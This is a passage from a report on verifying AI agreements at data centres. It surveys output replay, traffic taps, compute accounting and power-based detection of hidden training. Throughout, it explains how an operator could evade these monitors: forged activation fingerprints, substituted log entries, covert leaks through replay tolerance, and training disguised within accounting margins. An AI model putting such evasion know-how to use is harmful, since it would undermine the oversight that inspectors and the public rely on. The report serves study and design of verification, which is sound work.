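Karvonen and colleagues also describe Activation-DiFR, a more sensitive method in which the serving program records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activations. It can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. However, a dishonest provider could generate an answer with one model and then run the text through the declared model to get the right fingerprint. The extra run would cost too much for a company trying to save money by serving a cheaper model, but an operator set on misuse might be willing to pay for it.

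Replaying answers can detect the use of a secretly trained model, but not the training itself. For declared training, Jin and colleagues replay parts of the fine-tuning job, as described earlier. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reports that their system adds 14 to 83 per cent overhead. Training only an adapter saves less storage than the adapter's small size suggests, because the system must keep the same activations and gradients as in full fine-tuning. *ReplayAudit* (2026) also uses selective replay to audit outsourced fine-tuning.

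### Ordinary bugs

Rinberg and colleagues argue that the same check would find faults in the serving software, because it detects any departure from the expected output. Tests by Karvonen and colleagues support this. They simulated a bug that chose 1 per cent of tokens at random from the leading candidates, ignoring the model's scores. In their largest model, the standard average missed the subtlest version of the bug, but a measure that concentrated on rare, large differences detected it with 10,000 tokens.

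Karvonen and colleagues cite such a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

An operator might therefore want a verification server for its own purposes, which would make the server easier to accept in an agreement. But the operator could blame a bug for every suspicious result, and legitimate changes would make those results harder to interpret. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced. Two providers they contacted said they could not share details, and one of those added that it made changes regularly.

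The inspector could test such an excuse by asking the operator to add the alleged bug to the reference software and repeat the replay. If the bug caused the differences, most of them should disappear.

### A server that both sides trust

The verification server needs the model's weights, so an inspector cannot run it at their own site. It would have to be a locked machine in the operator's data centre or another place that both sides accept. The server also needs every registered adapter and the standing instructions used to produce each recorded answer.

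The operator may worry that the server re-running the sample will leak the weights or customers' requests, and the inspector may worry that the operator has altered it to approve everything. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using a protected environment, simple code and several servers run by independent teams. They would also limit outgoing data to little more than each server's verdict. Speed matters less here than in the main service, so the servers can be isolated from the network most of the time.

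Using different hardware for the verification server would make it harder for one flaw to compromise both systems, but it can also increase the differences that appear even when the record is honest. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, mixing hardware made almost no difference for the two 8-billion-parameter models but made the smallest changes in the 30-billion-parameter one undetectable. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found more mismatched tokens in models that use only some of their parts for each token, though they tested too few models to be sure that this design was the cause. All these models are far smaller than the trillion-parameter models an agreement might cover, so the inspector would need new measurements for the larger models.

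The operator must not be able to predict which entries the server will check, or it could behave honestly only for those. To prevent this, each side can contribute a secret random number, with the two combined only after the outside log has received the hashes of the entries. The seeds for the answers must also come from a process that the operator cannot influence. Otherwise the operator could try many seeds and keep whichever produced the answer it wanted, and the replay would still match.

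Replaying a sample of outputs takes a modest amount of computing power. Processing existing text is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating it. If all 10,000 accelerators at the example facility were generating answers, replaying 1 per cent of the answers would take the equivalent of about 10 to 33 accelerators. Long requests would increase that number, because the server also has to process them in full. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need for a trusted replay, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters.

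Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested replay with this technique. Both groups think it could work, but the facility might have to record how it chose each token and keep the small model available.

### Honest answers and missing entries

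A replay would not flag the engineering firm's employee, because the declared model, with the firm's registered adapter, received the request for a break-in plan and answered it normally. The verification server would generate almost exactly the same tokens, just as it would for a translated letter. However, the server has the decrypted request in memory, so it could also run the misuse classifier described earlier on every entry it checks.

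A missing entry is a harder problem because the verification server has nothing to replay. Rinberg and colleagues assume that a secure log contains every input, output and seed, and that no answer leaves without a matching request. An attacker who controls the serving program could break that assumption by sending the employee one answer and recording another that the declared model would have given. The replay would then match the record, and the inspector could discover the substitution only by comparing the record with the data that left the facility.

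## Recording all traffic and accounting for all computing time

To catch a program that sends the employee one answer and records another, the inspector needs a record of outgoing data made independently of the operator's software. That software also can't be relied on to record undeclared work, such as the secret fine-tuning. The inspector can look for such work in the traffic on the cables that carry results out of the building, or in computing time that the declared jobs do not explain.

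### Taps on every outside link

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, proposes a device that would sit on every cable linking the data centre to the outside world. It would normally be placed where the traffic is unencrypted, and would work in four steps.

1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because the operator could use them to carry a hidden message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
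2. It hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the inspector, over a separate optical fibre.
3. The operator keeps the full text of everything that passed, and notes which requests and answers went into which hash.
4. Later, the inspector picks a hash and challenges the operator to explain it. The operator sends the text to a verification facility, which replays the work and recomputes the hash. The inspector learns whether the two match but does not see the text.

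If the program sent the employee a break-in plan, the hash covers that plan even if the usage record contains harmless text instead. The harmless text would therefore fail a challenge, and handing over the real plan would let the verification facility run the misuse classifier on it.

Neither side has to trust a chip that the other could have tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues wanted to avoid a jointly trusted chip because no single method of checking one can reliably rule out a hidden circuit. They instead use optical splitters, passive components that divide the light in a fibre between two outputs. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave. The operator also controls a component that evens out their timing, and a second splitter lets the inspector confirm that this component hasn't changed the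 hashes.

If users' requests to a hardware-locked facility stay encrypted until they reach the protected environment, the device would hash the encrypted traffic, and somebody would have to keep the keys for each session. In the proposal the operator keeps them, but the operator could then read requests that the lock was meant to hide. The approved program could instead keep the keys and release them only to the verification facility.

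Storing all the traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes of text a year for 100,000 accelerators running at full speed, which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives. At the same rate, the example facility would need about €2.25 million. Most of this volume is formatting that services add to each token, so a sensible design would store much less. Customers' objections to retention may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

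### How many records to challenge

The inspector can challenge only a sample of the hashes. If a fraction p of the records are false and the inspector challenges k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 0.1 per cent, 3,200 challenges give a 96 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance takes roughly 3 divided by p challenges. This number does not depend on the total amount of traffic, so 3,200 challenges would work equally well at a facility a hundred times as large.

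| Share of records that are false | Challenges for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Sampling suits an agreement on large training runs, because an operator who hides a large part of the facility's work has to falsify many records, but in-place misuse may require falsifying very few. If the example facility answered a million requests in a month and the operator falsified only one answer, the inspector would have to check 950,000 of the month's million records for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling would then save the inspector almost no work.

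An inspector gains more from choosing where to sample than from taking more samples. Suppose the operator falsified the records of all 300 forbidden answers to the engineering firm, which also sent 10,000 harmless requests. An inspector sampling the whole facility would need about 10,000 challenges to catch this, as with opening usage records at random. If the inspector had reason to suspect the firm and could tell which hashes came from its connections, about 100 would be enough.

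### What the taps would miss

Taps on the outside links are meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the taps don't directly prevent the work itself. The operator could still train the secret adapter, and the taps would have nothing to record until someone used it to answer a request from outside. Even then, the inspector would have to challenge one of those answers.

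Incoming information is also unconstrained. Requests can contain any text or images, so an outsider could hide training data or instructions in ordinary-looking prompts. The inspector would hold a hash of each prompt but couldn't use it to detect the hidden content.

The scheme also depends on physical monitoring of the site, because a hidden radio or a signal on the power line would bypass the taps. Cankaya and colleagues leave these risks to other security measures. An official inside the building could also read a break-in plan on a screen and carry it out in a notebook.

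Even if all other routes are closed, legitimate answers can still carry some information out, because a replay has to tolerate small differences between honest runs. Cankaya and colleagues use results from Rinberg and colleagues to estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. If each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second, the example facility could leak up to 2 megabits a second. This worst case assumes that every accelerator is busy and the operator controls every answer.

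| What the operator wants to smuggle out | Size | Time at 2 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1 terabyte | About 46 days |
| The secret adapter | 84 megabytes | Under 6 minutes |
| A break-in plan | 6 kilobytes | About a fortieth of a second |

Software that gives exactly the same result on every run could stop most of this leak, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent open-source work that achieves this for a large model. The operator could also send messages by faking hardware failures partway through answers. At normal failure rates, this would carry only about 60 bits a day at the example facility, so sending the break-in plan would take about two years.

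Nobody has yet built the device. Its main components are already in commercial use, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They also want specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

### Adding up the computing time

The taps can't show what happens inside, so the inspector also needs evidence about the accelerators. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what every chip did. The inspector checks the register, partly by having some of the declared jobs rerun in a data centre both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

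The example facility has 10,000 accelerators, or 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. Suppose the inspector can account for them to within 2 per cent.

| | Accelerator-hours a day | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Eight accelerators misused for a day | 192 | 0.08% |
| Secret fine-tuning on 64 accelerators | 1,536 | 0.64% |
| Margin of error | 4,800 | 2% |

Both violations fall within the margin, and the fine-tuning job's daily share is the same whether the job lasts two days or three. The operator could hide the fine-tuning job by reporting that every customer's job took 0.64 per cent longer than it did. The operator could misuse 200 accelerators all year without exceeding the margin.

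A margin of 2 per cent may also be optimistic. One way to check the register is to measure the electricity used, since every calculation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work an energy reading leaves possible. They write a chip's power as

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes and P₀ is the power used for everything else. The inspector can measure P, but the operator influences both r and P₀. On an NVIDIA A100 chip, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19, because some data make the circuits switch more often than others.

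An operator could therefore declare a job that might plausibly take a lot of energy, run it with data that take little, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most hidden work that the reading could miss, as a share of the chip's capacity, is the smaller of

(hΔr + ΔP₀/F_max) / r_c and (1 − h)γ.

The first expression is the limit set by energy and the second is the limit set by time. Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, Δr and ΔP₀ are the uncertainties in r and P₀, F_max is the chip's top speed, r_c is the least energy a hidden operation can use, and γ is how much faster hidden work can run by using a simpler number format.

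With h at 0.42, the measured values give

(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

for energy and 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 for time. The reading could therefore miss more hidden work than the chip could do in the declared format if it did nothing else. This is a theoretical worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues also staged actual runs that hid work worth up to 41 per cent of capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

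The limit would fall to about 7 per cent if the inspector could observe the chip's clock speed, re-run the declared work and assume that hidden work uses as much energy as a real language model's calculations. Ruling out the low power draw of a cold, idle chip would lower it to 5.9 per cent, and a trusted report of the chip's overhead power would lower it to 3 per cent. However, no method of observing the clock independently is ready for use. The measurements also come from single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the calculation for a whole facility. If the 3 per cent limit did apply to the example facility, 300 accelerators could still be hidden there, nearly five times as many as the fine-tuning used.

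Checking individual accelerators at random would avoid much of this problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest that FlexHEG processors could save snapshots of memory for comparison with the declared job. If the inspector examined snapshots from 100 randomly chosen accelerators each day, the sampling formula gives a 47 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 64 used for fine-tuning on a given day, and an 85 per cent chance over three days. Picking at least one of the eight misused accelerators within a day with 95 per cent probability would take about 3,700 snapshots. As with replays, the choice of accelerators would have to be unpredictable.

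### Recognising training from power and network use

Workload classification means trying to identify the kind of work a chip is doing without reading its data. Training should be recognisable because it has steps that inference lacks, such as the optimizer's weight updates. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that a chip's power briefly dips during these updates.

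Researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent when adapter training was mixed with ordinary inference. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current raised this to at least 98 per cent.

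That exception is the closest match to the secret fine-tuning. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, also found disguised adapter training the hardest to detect. They used readings that NVIDIA chips already report once a second, such as temperature, memory use and power. Across nine types of chip, their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate overall, but only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads. Their method needs no new sensors, but unlike with an external probe, the inspector must be sure that the operator can't falsify the readings.

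At this scale, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari report false alarms on 3.06 per cent of work that isn't training. At that rate, a check of the example facility would wrongly flag about 300 accelerators, compared with at most 64 that were being misused.

Another approach is to record the declared work and flag anything that differs from it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle and while it served a small model, then monitored it for departures from those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, although it had been given no examples of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity, most of which was idle time.

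At that rate, one such monitor on every accelerator in the example facility would together produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The inspector could ignore brief alarms, since a job running for days should keep 64 monitors in alarm almost continuously. But the operator could spread the same work over all 10,000 accelerators, with each training in short bursts for only about nine minutes a day. Kimpson's monitor caught bursts of about five seconds, so the inspector would need to look for patterns among many brief alarms.

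The monitor also depends on reference recordings that contain no hidden training, and the inspector has to make these on the operator's own chips. In one test, Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor with training disguised as well as a violator might disguise it. Kimpson used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, and did not test the disguised adapter training that caused the most trouble in the other two studies.

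A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper than 10,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a way to detect large training runs from the rhythm in power use that occurs as thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It still detected 87 per cent of runs within a day when they used the best disguise, which in a small experiment increased the computing needed for training by 93 per cent.

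But the method is meant for training runs that dominate the facility. The simulated building also contained four small fine-tuning jobs, each about 1.25 per cent of the AI load, which the researchers treated as normal background. The secret job at the example facility is about half the size of one of these. The operator could also hide the rhythm of a large run's power draw by placing batteries between the chips and the meter, though the inspector could respond by metering the batteries.

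Limits on network speed can restrict training, just as monitoring network use can detect it. Machines training a large model together must exchange huge numbers of gradients, while machines answering requests send out only small amounts of text. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would make a large training run impractical, but the secret fine-tuning needs only 64 accelerators and would fit inside one group. Even across groups, an adapter with 42 million parameters has about one 24,000th as many gradients to exchange as a model with a trillion.

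Baker and colleagues suggest tapping the connections between chips and comparing the traffic with the declared work. This could expose an undeclared job inside a group of chips, but the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

### Whether this could work against a state

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, although rules on data-centre computation would first need years of work. They reached this conclusion while assuming that states would use AI for secret work and could spread training over many small sites. They think focused work could produce monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take years to reach most of the world's supply.

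Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is a well-resourced state, and doubt that classifying work by measurements such as power use would hold up against one. They are more hopeful if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record known examples of the permitted work. They say most of the methods they survey need years of research, but think states could probably verify many agreements if they had enough political will and accepted physical inspections where the technology falls short.

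These two assessments are closer than they appear, because Harack and colleagues don't rely mainly on classification. In their scheme, the operator commits to its data and code with hashes, and the parties build and secure a neutral data centre that later checks whether the computations followed the rules. The main difficulty is that data centre. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and without it there is nowhere to replay challenged records or re-run declared jobs.

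Baker and colleagues fall somewhere in between. They found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but expect states to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, they suggest combining the checks with interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence.

The tests on power use all came after Scher and Thiergart's report, and they somewhat weaken its case against classification. Disguising training is possible, but in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests it cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. That would be very expensive for a state trying to hide a run that already takes six months on thousands of chips. But even a 69 per cent cut in speed would lengthen the secret fine-tuning only from three days to about ten.
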